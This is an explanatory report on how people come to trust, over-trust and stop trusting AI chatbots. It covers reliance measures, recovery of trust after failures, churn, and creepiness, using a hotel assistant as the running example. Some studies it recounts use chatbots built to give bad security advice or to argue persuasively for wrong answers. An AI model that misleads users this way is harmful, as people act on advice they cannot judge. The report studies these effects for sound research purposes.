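Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Without highlighting, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, so people mostly stuck to their own opinions. Highlighting raised RAIR to about 39%, an increase of borderline statistical significance, and left RSR about the same.

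Average trust in the two groups was almost the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust survey would not have detected the change. The improvement had little practical value in this case because people's final accuracy was not significantly better than when they worked alone.

The two ratios need to be read together, because RAIR alone can make an explanation look successful even when it leads people to give up right answers of their own. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to switch to right advice when explanations included examples than when they listed the features behind a prediction. But people who saw examples were also less likely to keep a right answer of their own than people who saw no explanation.

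Asking people for their own answer first is now standard in this kind of research, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 studies. It suits a laboratory better than a hotel, where guests usually ask because they don't know the answer. An operator could instead recruit a test panel and include some deliberately wrong answers, which it should not give to paying customers. Panels also have a weakness, because participants in 20 of the 22 studies lacked relevant expertise, and the tasks often did not matter to them.

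The ratios also leave out the 60 guests who were wrong from the start and whose error the assistant confirmed. The assistant did not change their minds, but a guest who vaguely hoped for a refund and now has the promise in writing will be much angrier at the front desk. Both ratios are undefined (zero divided by zero) for someone who never disagrees with the AI. It therefore makes sense to report RAIR and RSR alongside the plain acceptance rates.

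### How users lose track of which answers to believe

Suppose that 100 of the hotel's 1,000 questions concern refunds and that 70 of those answers are wrong, compared with 30 of the other 900. Well-informed guests who learned that the chatbot had invented a refund policy would reject every refund answer and accept all the others, making 60 errors. The guests in the table made 410 errors because they also became more cautious about answers on breakfast and parking.

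People understandably generalise in this way, because a guest who has caught the assistant in one mistake doesn't know whether she has found a weak spot or a typical answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) suggests how harmful a wrong guess about a chatbot's weak spots can be. In its experiment, people rated how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. They were more likely to reject its answer when they thought the question was too hard for it. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong, but hurt them more when it was right.

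Lit and colleagues found a related problem in a study of security advice. Fifteen people set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help, choosing a password and configuring a firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and a screen lock. For the first three tasks, they used a chatbot trained to give sound advice. For the last two, the researchers switched, without telling the participants, to a version trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four letters or running several antivirus programs at once.

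Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Nobody reported suspecting a deception, but participants distrusted the chatbot in 17 of the 28 bad-advice tasks for which the researchers could classify their trust. One participant wrote of the password advice, "I didn't know if I could trust it", and then made a password from the name of someone they knew and the name of a pet. Another had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them because they had no experience with firewalls.

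Participants were much better at noticing mistakes they could see on the screen. They trusted the chatbot less when it gave the wrong location for a button, but accurate directions around the screen made them more willing to accept security advice they couldn't judge. Similarly, a guest at the hotel who finds that the assistant gave the correct breakfast time may take that as a reason to believe it about refunds, although the two answers have little to do with each other.

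The study was very small, and it pushed participants to comply by giving them no internet access and telling them to act on the chatbot's advice. It therefore cannot show how often employees at a real company would follow bad advice. But a guest who has only the chatbot to ask at midnight may be under similar pressure.

People who cannot judge an answer's content tend to judge it by how it is expressed. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) describes this as a halo effect, in which people notice one good quality, such as fluency or politeness, and assume that the chatbot must be accurate too. Seeing the chatbot fail does not necessarily stop them from doing this, since the wrong answer may have been as polished as the right ones.

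A wary guest might test the chatbot. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to probe a chatbot for problematic, questionable or unfair replies and flag any they found. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the faults they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, including many who had started out sceptical.

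Ratings rose whether or not people had found a problem. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the same research, many participants used trick questions to check the chatbot for themselves, and assumed it was reliable if it didn't slip up. Its professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations swayed them. They looked for obvious problems, such as political favouritism, and were poorly equipped to notice subtler ones.

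A short test is weak evidence of reliability. The hotel's assistant is wrong one time in ten, so even a guest who can recognise every wrong answer has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding none when she asks five unrelated questions. Finding none should raise her confidence a little, but correct answers about the pool are almost no evidence that the assistant will be right about refunds.

Tolsdorf and colleagues measured how trustworthy people found the chatbot, so their results do not show that people accepted more wrong answers. Part of the rise in trust may have been reasonable, because people had spent time with a mostly helpful chatbot. But trust also rose among people who had just found a fault, and it is hard to argue that they were matching their trust to the chatbot's reliability. Operators should be wary of taking a recovery in trust scores as a sign that users now know what the chatbot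 gets wrong.

### Checking answers elsewhere

A guest who doubts the assistant can look up the answer. Yazan and colleagues tested how well this protects people from wrong answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of its answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. About half used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and phrases like "Amazing question!".

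People who trusted chatbots more did better when this one was right and worse when it was wrong (coefficients of 0.54 and −0.37 in the researchers' model). Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average, or higher than about five people in six, had roughly 70% higher odds of a correct final answer when the chatbot was right and roughly 30% lower odds when it was wrong. Over all six questions, the two effects cancelled out, and trust made no detectable difference to accuracy. If a chatbot were right nine times in ten, trusting users would be more accurate on average but would still do worse when it was wrong.

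Yazan and colleagues treated trust as something people already had before the experiment, but measured it after the task. Some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes. Trust and accuracy were linked, but it is less certain which caused which.

Whether people checked answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People with high trust in chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere and tended to ask the same chatbot further questions. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes similarly circular checking among 20 novices who used ChatGPT to draw and interpret charts. Anyone who wanted to check ChatGPT's interpretation had to look at the chart, which ChatGPT had also made and which could be flawed.

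Visiting more web pages did not make people more accurate, but those who consulted other AI tools did better. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, then looked for one source that agreed. But the questions were unusually hard to answer by searching the web, because the researchers chose ones on which sources conflicted and took the wrong options from misleading search results. A hotel guest can check a chatbot's answer about cancellation more easily, by reading the terms on her booking confirmation.

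The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66, compared with 0.72 for wrong ones), so the simpler conclusion seems to be that warmth makes people agree more in general. Yazan and colleagues interpret the result as an effect on overreliance in particular, because the result for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided what to believe, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

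Knowing more about AI and chatbots did help people reject wrong answers. It did not make them check more often, so it presumably helped them judge what they found.

### Do contradictory answers make people more careful?

Users who see several of a chatbot's possible replies to a question might notice disagreements and stop accepting whichever answer came first. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this on 252 people in *One vs. Many*. Participants first guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany, with equally plausible supporting details. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read.

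Participants who saw contradictory passages thought the AI was less capable. They also scored somewhat better on the questions, after the researchers controlled for how many of the passages were correct. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". The improvement was clear only among people who read two passages. Among those who read three, contradictions still lowered their opinion of the AI but did not significantly improve their understanding.

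Lee and colleagues also counted how many people abandoned their first answer for the AI's. When people saw a single passage, or several that agreed, nearly everyone whose first answer differed from the AI's switched, and only three people in the whole experiment kept theirs. When people read three passages and one disagreed with the other two, more of them kept their first answer. Sorting these counts by Schemmer and colleagues' proposed method shows who benefited.

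| | Passages all agreed, or only one passage | One of three passages disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then switched to the AI's right answer (RAIR) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right at first, then kept that answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 1 of 19 (5%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |

In the second column, the AI's answer means the answer that two of the three passages gave. Contradiction kept some people who had been right from the start from being misled, but it also kept a similar share of the others from accepting a correction they needed. People switched to the majority answer 71% of the time when it was right and 69% of the time when it was wrong, so they had become more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The hotel's guests changed in the same way after the incident. The groups are small, especially those in the bottom row, and the exact percentages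 could easily shift in a larger study.

The participants' comments show how they chose between contradictory answers. One picked the passage that seemed more "fluent". Another was confident because Germany had come up in two passages out of three. Trusting the majority answer is sensible if a chatbot's errors vary, but it fails when the chatbot makes the same mistake most of the time.

Lee and colleagues could not measure switching when two passages contradicted each other, because there was no majority answer. This arrangement helped comprehension most, but there is no evidence about how it affects reliance.

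The harm from showing more than one passage also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Lee and colleagues used their data to simulate AI models with accuracies from 50% to 98%. As accuracy rose, two passages contradicted each other less often, and showing both did less harm to people's opinion of the AI. Showing three passages still lowered that opinion even when the model was nearly always right, which could lead people to ignore a very capable chatbot. Two passages also take longer to read than one, and a hotel guest who only wants to know when breakfast ends may not want the extra reading.

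Contradictions can also appear within a single reply. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a chatbot explained its answer, people relied on the answer more, even when it was wrong. Inconsistencies in the explanation could reduce this overreliance. This only works if people notice the inconsistencies, and a guest skimming a long reply on her phone may miss them.

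An operator can use inconsistency to find errors without showing the inconsistency to users. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that detected factual errors by looking for inconsistent claims. The hotel could ask its assistant each common question 20 times, in different words, and have an employee check any question whose answers vary. This would miss mistakes that the assistant repeats every time, so someone would still have to compare the consistent answers with the hotel's policies.

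## Estimating how far trust falls and when it returns

The hotel manager can find out how guests behave this week by counting the chatbot answers they accept. She may also want to predict how they will behave in three months, because she would waste a lot of money trying to win back their trust if it was about to return anyway. The prediction depends on when the failure happened, how serious it was, how often it recurred, whether guests noticed it and whether they ever use the chatbot again.

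### One breakdown in three tasks

Two experiments tracked users' trust in a fictitious bank's chatbot through a failure and afterwards. The first, reported in *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022), had 251 people ask about loan interest rates, then about applying for a loan, then for an appointment with an adviser. For 89 of them, the chatbot failed to understand the second question and gave up after a second attempt. After all three tasks, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they could depend on the chatbot for each question and in general.

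Trust in the chatbot fell sharply for the task it failed, but hardly changed for the next one. Among people who used a version with a human name and picture, average trust ratings went from 5.8 on the first task to 1.4 on the second, which failed, and 5.2 on the third. The third-task ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen no breakdown. But general trust averaged only 3.5 in this group, compared with 5.3 among people who had used the same version without a breakdown. If the chatbot understood the question once the person reworded it, general trust was not significantly lower than with no breakdown, so an operator shouldn't count every "please rephrase" as a full failure.

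The breakdown always came second, so this experiment could not show whether timing matters. Følstad and the same two colleagues varied the timing in a later study, in which 257 people in the UK each used a prototype banking and insurance chatbot for three tasks. They were randomly assigned to a breakdown on the first, second or third task, or to none. About half had high-stakes tasks: a cash machine had swallowed their card, an unknown transaction had appeared in their account, or they wanted to insure their car for a trip abroad. The others asked about loan rates, automatic payments and the cost of changing banks. In a breakdown, the chatbot misinterpreted the request, asked the person to rephrase it, and then said it could not help.

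This time participants rated each task right after finishing it, and the chatbot as a whole at the end. The table gives the average ratings, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Breakdown on | Stakes | Trust on task 1 | Trust on task 2 | Trust on task 3 | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task | High | 5.9 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| No task | Low | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| First task | High | 1.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
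| First task | Low | 1.0 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| Second task | High | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Second task | Low | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Third task | High | 5.8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Third task | Low | 5.3 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

The later the breakdown came, the lower overall trust was at the end. With both levels of stakes combined, trust averaged 5.2 without a breakdown, 4.3 after a breakdown on the first task, 3.9 on the second and 3.5 on the third. These are drops of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3 standard deviations, and the last is very large for a psychology experiment. Whether and when a breakdown occurred accounted for about 20% of the variation in overall trust (a partial eta squared of 0.20, calculated from the reported F of 20.9). Participants in all three breakdown groups had one breakdown and two successes, so the number of failures cannot explain the differences between these groups.

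Følstad and colleagues offer two explanations. People may remember a recent breakdown more vividly when they fill in the final questionnaire, or the successes that follow an early breakdown may repair the damage. This experiment can't separate the two, because an early breakdown was both older and followed by more successes. The difference matters to the hotel because a guest who stays away for a month will come back less wary if time alone restores trust, but if successes restore it, she has to use the chatbot again first.

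Trust on individual tasks rebounded after a single success, with an effect size r of about 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. A second success did not consistently raise it further. Participants' mood recovered similarly. The only sign of a lingering effect was in the high-stakes group whose breakdown came second, which rated the third task 5.0, compared with 5.6 for people who had seen no breakdown. With about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

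Trust can fall even when nothing malfunctions. People with high-stakes tasks and no breakdown rated their trust at only 4.5 for the second task, which involved an unknown transaction. The chatbot responded as designed, asking a few questions and promising that an employee would look into it, but they trusted it less than when it dealt with the swallowed card.

### The stakes of the task and the severity of the error

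Surprisingly, the stakes made little difference. They accounted for less than 1% of the variation in overall trust, and a breakdown on a high-stakes task did not reduce trust significantly more than one on a low-stakes task. Ratings of the failed task could hardly have shown a difference, because both groups rated it close to 1, the bottom of the scale. Overall trust had more room to vary, but the stakes had no significant effect on it either.

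The simplest reason may be that participants were not dealing with their own money. When other people rated 60 banking tasks before the experiment, the riskier a task seemed, the less willing they were to use a chatbot for it (a correlation of −0.77). High stakes may therefore affect who uses a chatbot more than how they react when it fails. For example, a hotel guest seeking an expensive refund might call the front desk without trying the chatbot.

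The severity of an error can affect trust even when the stakes of the task do not. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people work with an AI that sorted images, not a chatbot. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each saw 14 images, and for most participants the AI raised one false alarm. This mistake was mild or severe, and came first, last or at a random point.

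Trust, rated from 1 to 5, averaged 3.03 after severe mistakes and 3.27 in the mild conditions. It was lowest when a severe mistake came last, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Severity, timing and their combination each accounted for only a few per cent of the variation. The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military setting, where one participant wrote that the mistake "could have ended lives". In that setting, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final mistake than after no mistake.

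The two studies are compatible if what matters is the harm a reply could do. In the bank experiment, even a high-stakes breakdown only left the customer without an answer, which is annoying but safe. If the hotel's chatbot cannot answer a refund question, the guest has to call, but if it promises a refund that does not exist, she could lose the price of the room. Nobody seems to have compared these two failures directly in a service chatbot. Until someone does, an operator would do better to judge severity by what a user could lose by believing the reply than by how important the topic sounds.

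Both studies suggest that late failures are worse, but Freel and colleagues cite an earlier robot experiment in which severe errors at the beginning did more damage than severe errors at the end. Early failures may also do more damage in real life, where a customer can leave before the chatbot improves.

### Five confident mistakes

The bank chatbot admitted that it could not help, whereas *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a system is confident but wrong. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a percentage showing its confidence. For each question, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then found out whether they were correct. The researchers invented the questions, so nobody could know the answers and the confidence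 figure was the only useful clue.

Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy. One group saw only such questions. Another saw ten of them, then five that the AI answered wrongly with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal questions. The five wrong answers lowered the average bet from about 7 cents to about 5, and the share of correct decisions from 89% to 78%.

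Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes. One mistake lowered bets by about half a cent, which was not statistically significant, and three lowered them by a statistically significant 0.8 cents. The drop reached 1.4 cents after five mistakes and was no larger after seven or nine. Participants' earnings kept falling, though, from 207 cents with no confident mistakes to 158 after five and 118 after nine.

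Bets had not recovered by the last 20 questions, when people who had seen five confident mistakes bet 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 for those who had seen none. By then they judged the answers almost as well as the others (90% correct, against 92%). They had relearned how to read the confidence figure but were still reluctant to bet on it. The hotel's guests might likewise keep double-checking sound answers long after they have worked out which ones to doubt.

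The loss of trust also spread between topics. When the AI made confident mistakes only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. A guest who catches the hotel's assistant in a confident error about refunds may therefore also trust it less on other questions, such as breakfast hours.

Right answers given with low confidence also did harm, though less than confident mistakes. After the first 15 questions, participants who had seen five such answers earned about 4.2 cents a question, compared with 5.2 in the undisturbed group and 4.0 after confident mistakes. An operator who makes a chatbot hedge everything would avoid confident mistakes, but people would ignore some of its good answers.

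The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. People bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right, so a small bet might mean they doubted themselves rather than the AI. The average session lasted 6.7 minutes, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call the effect long-term.

### How quick recovery and lasting damage fit together

Trust recovered after a single success in one set of results but stayed low for 45 questions in the other. Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. When users rate a task they have just completed, they are judging an answer they have already seen. If the bank's chatbot explained car insurance properly, they have little reason to rate that answer lower because of an earlier problem. Bets and general ratings of the chatbot concern answers whose accuracy is still unknown. The bank's customers had not recovered on the general rating either, because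 after an early breakdown and two successes, their ratings were still almost a full point below those of people who had seen no breakdown.

The type of failure probably also matters. When a chatbot admits that it can't help, the customer knows which question it failed on, and its other answers look no worse than before. Five wrong answers given with high confidence are more damaging because they make people doubt the chatbot's confidence, which they use to judge every later answer. This would also explain why the damage in the betting game spread to other subjects, whereas the bank's customers rated each task separately.

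The studies also differed in the number of failures. Participants in the bank experiments experienced at most one breakdown, and a single confident mistake in the betting game had no clear effect. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports a pattern that fits both results. Trust reset from one task to the next, but it gradually fell over runs of misleading explanations that people had detected and rose over runs of good ones.

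None of these findings show what happens to trust over weeks. The typical participant in the study by Følstad and colleagues finished in under 12 minutes, so "quick" and "lasting" both describe changes over minutes.

### Language-model chatbots and errors that nobody notices

Nobody appears to have repeated the bank experiment with a language-model chatbot. The closest recent work is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), which measures the fall in reliance but not its recovery. American students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer four times, twice or not at all, depending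 on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

In the first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, an assistant that had been right all four previous times persuaded 95% of them, and one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61%. Some students would have changed their answer anyway because they had been unsure about the fifth question, but 61% is still more than chance would produce.

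In the second experiment, nobody told the students the correct answers, and the assistant's record made almost no difference. It persuaded 90% of them after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones. In a questionnaire afterwards, students said the assistant that gave wrong answers had been wrong somewhat more often than the one that gave right answers, but this suspicion had not changed what they did.

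The third experiment was a harder test, because in the last conversation the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the student felt 95% sure of. Students who had been told the correct answers to earlier questions gave way 67% of the time to an assistant with a perfect record and 21% of the time to one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who have learned to trust a chatbot because of its good record are therefore easier to mislead when it makes a mistake.

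Trust started high and fell only when people learned about mistakes, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and build up. Their assistant was designed to persuade, unlike a normal service chatbot, and its users were students with little at stake. Still, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found something similar when people judged flawed reasoning from a language model. Those who spotted the flaw trusted the model less, but those who missed it trusted it almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound.

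The hotel's guests therefore lose trust when they discover a mistake, which may be long after the chatbot made it. If the chatbot invents a cancellation policy in May and guests only try to cancel in August, a survey in June would show healthy trust, and the manager might wrongly conclude that the mistake had done no harm.

People also differ widely in how they react once they know that chatbots hallucinate. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations had affected their trust. Of the 187 respondents who used such tools, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Some in the last group had not known about hallucinations and seem to have lost trust during the survey, after seeing an example. The answers rely on memory and come mostly from people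 who still used the technology, so those who had given it up are largely missing. Still, the results suggest that an average fall in trust of, say, 20% could consist of many customers who barely react and a minority who react strongly.

### A simple forecasting model

A rough model can help an operator see how these pieces interact. The one below is an illustration and its numbers are not fitted to any data. Trust runs from 0 to 1. Each success closes 10% of the gap between current trust and full trust, and each failure that the user notices removes 40% of current trust:

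After a success: new trust = old trust + 0.10 × (1 − old trust)

After a failure: new trust = 0.60 × old trust

A guest's trust starts at 0.80 and drops to 0.48 after one failure. Each success then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so the first closes a tenth of 0.52 and raises her trust to 0.532, and the second raises it to about 0.58. The gains keep shrinking, and after nine successes her trust is 0.799, so she needs ten to pass 0.80 again.

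| Starting from 0.80 | Trust afterwards | Successes needed to pass 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 0.48 | 10 |
| Two failures in a row | 0.29 | 13 |
| Five failures in a row | 0.06 | 15 |

Each further failure reduces trust less than the one before, because there is less trust left to lose. Some research on robots is consistent with this. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure, and suggests that people adapt more easily to a repeated failure than to varied, unpredictable ones. But in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's second failure, on a different task, reduced trust slightly more than its first.

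The model also predicts where trust will settle. If users notice a failure in a share p of conversations, gains and losses balance when trust is (1 − p) ÷ (1 + 3p). The hotel's assistant is wrong 10% of the time, so trust would average about 0.69 if guests noticed every mistake and about 0.83 if they noticed half. An operator could therefore raise trust by making mistakes harder to spot, which is one reason a high trust score is a poor target.

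The model underestimates how much the timing of a breakdown affected trust in the experiments. For three tasks with one breakdown, it correctly predicts that trust ends lower when the breakdown comes later, but the predicted difference between a breakdown in the first task and one in the third is only 0.08. In the data from Følstad and colleagues, converted to the same scale, the difference is 0.14. Either successes repair trust faster than the model predicts, or people were influenced by whatever had happened last.

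The betting game contradicts the model in the opposite direction. In the model, every success that two people share reduces the difference between them by a tenth, so only 7% of it remains after 25 successes. The real difference did not shrink. It was 1.2 cents up to the fortieth question and 1.5 cents after that. No single pair of rates can match both experiments, so an operator needs different assumptions for admitted breakdowns and for confident mistakes. For confident mistakes, it might assume that successes move trust towards a lower ceiling, such as 0.75. Trust would then never pass 0.80 again.

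The hotel could replace the invented rates with measured ones by asking a test panel how willing they are to rely on the chatbot's next answer. If their average score falls from 0.75 to 0.60 after a failure, that failure removed 20% of their trust. If it rises to 0.64 after the next success, the success closed 10% of the gap between 0.60 and full trust at 1. The manager should measure these rates separately for different kinds of failure.

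She also has to convert the number of successes into time. A heavy ChatGPT user might get ten good answers in a day. A guest who stays at the hotel twice a year and asks one question per visit would need five years.

### Customers who do not come back

All of these forecasts assume that people keep using the chatbot. Participants in the bank experiments had to attempt every task, so those whose chatbot failed on the first task then saw it succeed twice. A real customer can leave after the first failure and never see the chatbot succeed. Følstad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also discarded 77 of 334 responses because tasks were missing. The remaining groups were similar in size, so there is no sign that breakdowns made people quit, but the researchers were paying them to take part.

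Figures on what customers do outside the laboratory are weaker. Gartner (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on customer service, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. While 49% said they would have accepted a chatbot if one had been offered, only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they contacted customer service.

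People may not act on these survey answers, for instance when a chatbot is the only help available. Gartner attributes the gap between 49% and 7% to customers' past experiences with chatbots, but the wording of the question suggests that some of the willing customers had not been offered a chatbot. Gartner's announcement also gives no figure for how many people would phone a company again after a bad call, so it's unclear how much of the reluctance is specific to chatbots.

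Willingness to return was already low in the winter of 2022–23. FutureCIO's *Customer adoption remains low despite significant chatbot investments* describes an earlier Gartner survey of 497 customers, from that winter, in which 8% had used a chatbot in their latest service contact and just 25% said they would use that chatbot again. The best predictor of willingness to return was whether the chatbot had moved the customer's problem forward, which explained 18% of the variation. Customers now also have more alternatives, and in the 2026 survey they were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot.

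When users leave after a failure, trust can seem to recover much more than it has. Suppose that 100 hotel guests each experience one failure and their trust drops to 0.48 in the model above. If 27 of them come back and have ten good conversations, their trust rises to 0.82. If the other 73 stay at 0.48, the average for all 100 is 0.57. A questionnaire inside the chat window would reach only the guests who returned, so it would show trust fully restored. To measure trust among the rest, the hotel has to contact a sample of everyone who experienced the failure, including those who now phone the front desk or book somewhere else.

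## Finding the source of discomfort, anger and blame

If 73 of 100 hotel guests never go back to the assistant after it fails, the manager knows how many users she has lost but not why. One guest had expected more, another found the assistant creepy, a third badly needed a room that night and felt helpless, and a fourth was furious before he started typing. All four might write "your chatbot is useless", but the hotel would have to make a different change for each.

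### Expectations the chatbot did not meet

When a product performs worse than a customer expected, researchers call the gap an expectancy violation. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) measured it as the difference between two ratings. In one experiment, 171 people imagined that they wanted to buy a camera before a trip. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they expected the shop's chatbot to do for them, chatted with it, and then rated how much it had done.

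Some participants used a chatbot called "the Automated Customer Service Center", and the others used Jamie, which followed the same script but had a picture and called itself "I". Participants expected more of Jamie (5.50, compared with 4.94) but afterwards rated the two chatbots about equally (3.88 for Jamie and 4.09 for the other). Jamie therefore fell short of expectations by 1.62 points, compared with 0.85 for the plain chatbot.

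A guest can feel let down by an assistant that worked as designed, because the hotel led her to expect more. Some companies encourage high expectations. Crolic and colleagues mention Tinka, a T-Mobile chatbot that the company said had an IQ of 18,456. If a guest complains that she thought the assistant could change her booking, the manager should read its welcome message before looking for a fault in the software.

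People also tend to assume that what is easy for them is easy for AI. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans. When Bing's chatbot insisted on the wrong year, it failed at something most children can do, so a user might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it could do nothing harder.

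### Creepiness

Creepiness is the unease people feel when they cannot tell what something is or what it wants. To study it, Babak Taheri and colleagues surveyed 340 adults in the United Kingdom who had used chatbots to book hotels. According to Texas A&M's press release, *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can 'creep out' customers*, three flaws were linked to creepiness: inaccuracy, incredibility (the chatbot seemed deceptive) and intrusiveness. Inaccuracy had the strongest link, more than four times as strong as incredibility's.

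This order is surprising, since a chatbot that lies or pries sounds much creepier than one that quotes the wrong room rate. Wrong prices may unsettle people. But people who dislike a chatbot may also give it worse ratings on every question, in which case some of the "creepiness" would be annoyance.

The release also states that discomfort reduced users' willingness to continue with the chatbot by "nearly 38%". It doesn't explain how the researchers calculated this figure, but it reports the strength of inaccuracy as a path coefficient, and the 38% may well be another, of about −0.38. If so, and if the coefficient is standardised, people whose creepiness score was one standard deviation higher had a willingness score 0.38 standard deviations lower, not 38% lower, with the other factors in the model held constant. Suppose that willingness averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation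 of 1.3. The difference would then be about half a point, or 10% of the average. Hotels should not use the 38% figure to estimate how many chatbot bookings they would lose.

The survey cannot establish what caused what. Someone who is nervous about technology may notice more errors and also find chatbots creepier, and someone who gave up on a booking may remember the chatbot less kindly. *Creepiness* (Rajaobelina, Prom Tep and colleagues, 2021) examined technology anxiety and privacy concerns as possible sources of the feeling, alongside the chatbot's usability. One guest could therefore find a reply creepy when another guest would not.

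Experiments give firmer evidence that surprise contributes to discomfort, though the closest one did not involve chatbots or machine errors. In *Why AI robot chefs backfire*, people found a restaurant advertisement more unexpected when it showed a robot chef, and those who found it more unexpected also tended to find it creepier and were less interested in buying.

Taheri's team also invokes the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 proposal that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and start to repel them. Crolic and colleagues describe one explanation, that such a robot looks more capable than it turns out to be. If so, the uncanny valley is partly an expectancy violation, and a complaint about a creepy chatbot may need the same remedy as a complaint about a disappointing one.

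### Distress and avoidance

Some customers leave because they feel they can do nothing about the problem. According to the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, a person first judges whether a situation threatens them, and then whether they can deal with it. If they think they can, they work on the problem, for instance by rewording a question. Otherwise, they tend to manage their feelings, sometimes by leaving.

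In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues applied this theory to service failures. In three experiments, people saw a screenshot of a failed attempt to book a restaurant table or a doctor's appointment, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they would avoid the company. One version of the chatbot was humanlike, with a name, a picture and messages in the first person, while the plain version referred to itself as "it".

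| Experiment | Human employee failed | Humanlike chatbot failed | Plain chatbot failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, business students in Asia | 5.31 | 5.62 | 5.95 |
| Restaurant, adults in the UK | not tested | 5.12 | 5.46 |
| Hospital, patients in South Asia | not tested | 3.46 | 4.66 |

The researchers recruited 296 students for one experiment and analysed data from 286, and the other two experiments had 169 and 176 participants. People were quite keen to avoid the restaurant whichever agent failed, but they were keener when it was a chatbot than when it was an employee, and keenest when the chatbot was plain. Their wish to avoid it came mostly from not getting a table, and the type of agent added at most about two-thirds of a point.

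Among the students, the difference between the agents was significant only when the table was for a wedding anniversary. For an ordinary dinner, avoidance averaged 5.54 after an employee failed and 5.86 after the plain chatbot failed. For the anniversary, the averages were 5.04 and 6.02. The gap tripled mainly because the students were more forgiving of the employee, though they were also slightly harsher on the chatbot. They may have assumed that a person who couldn't help had at least understood what the evening meant to them.

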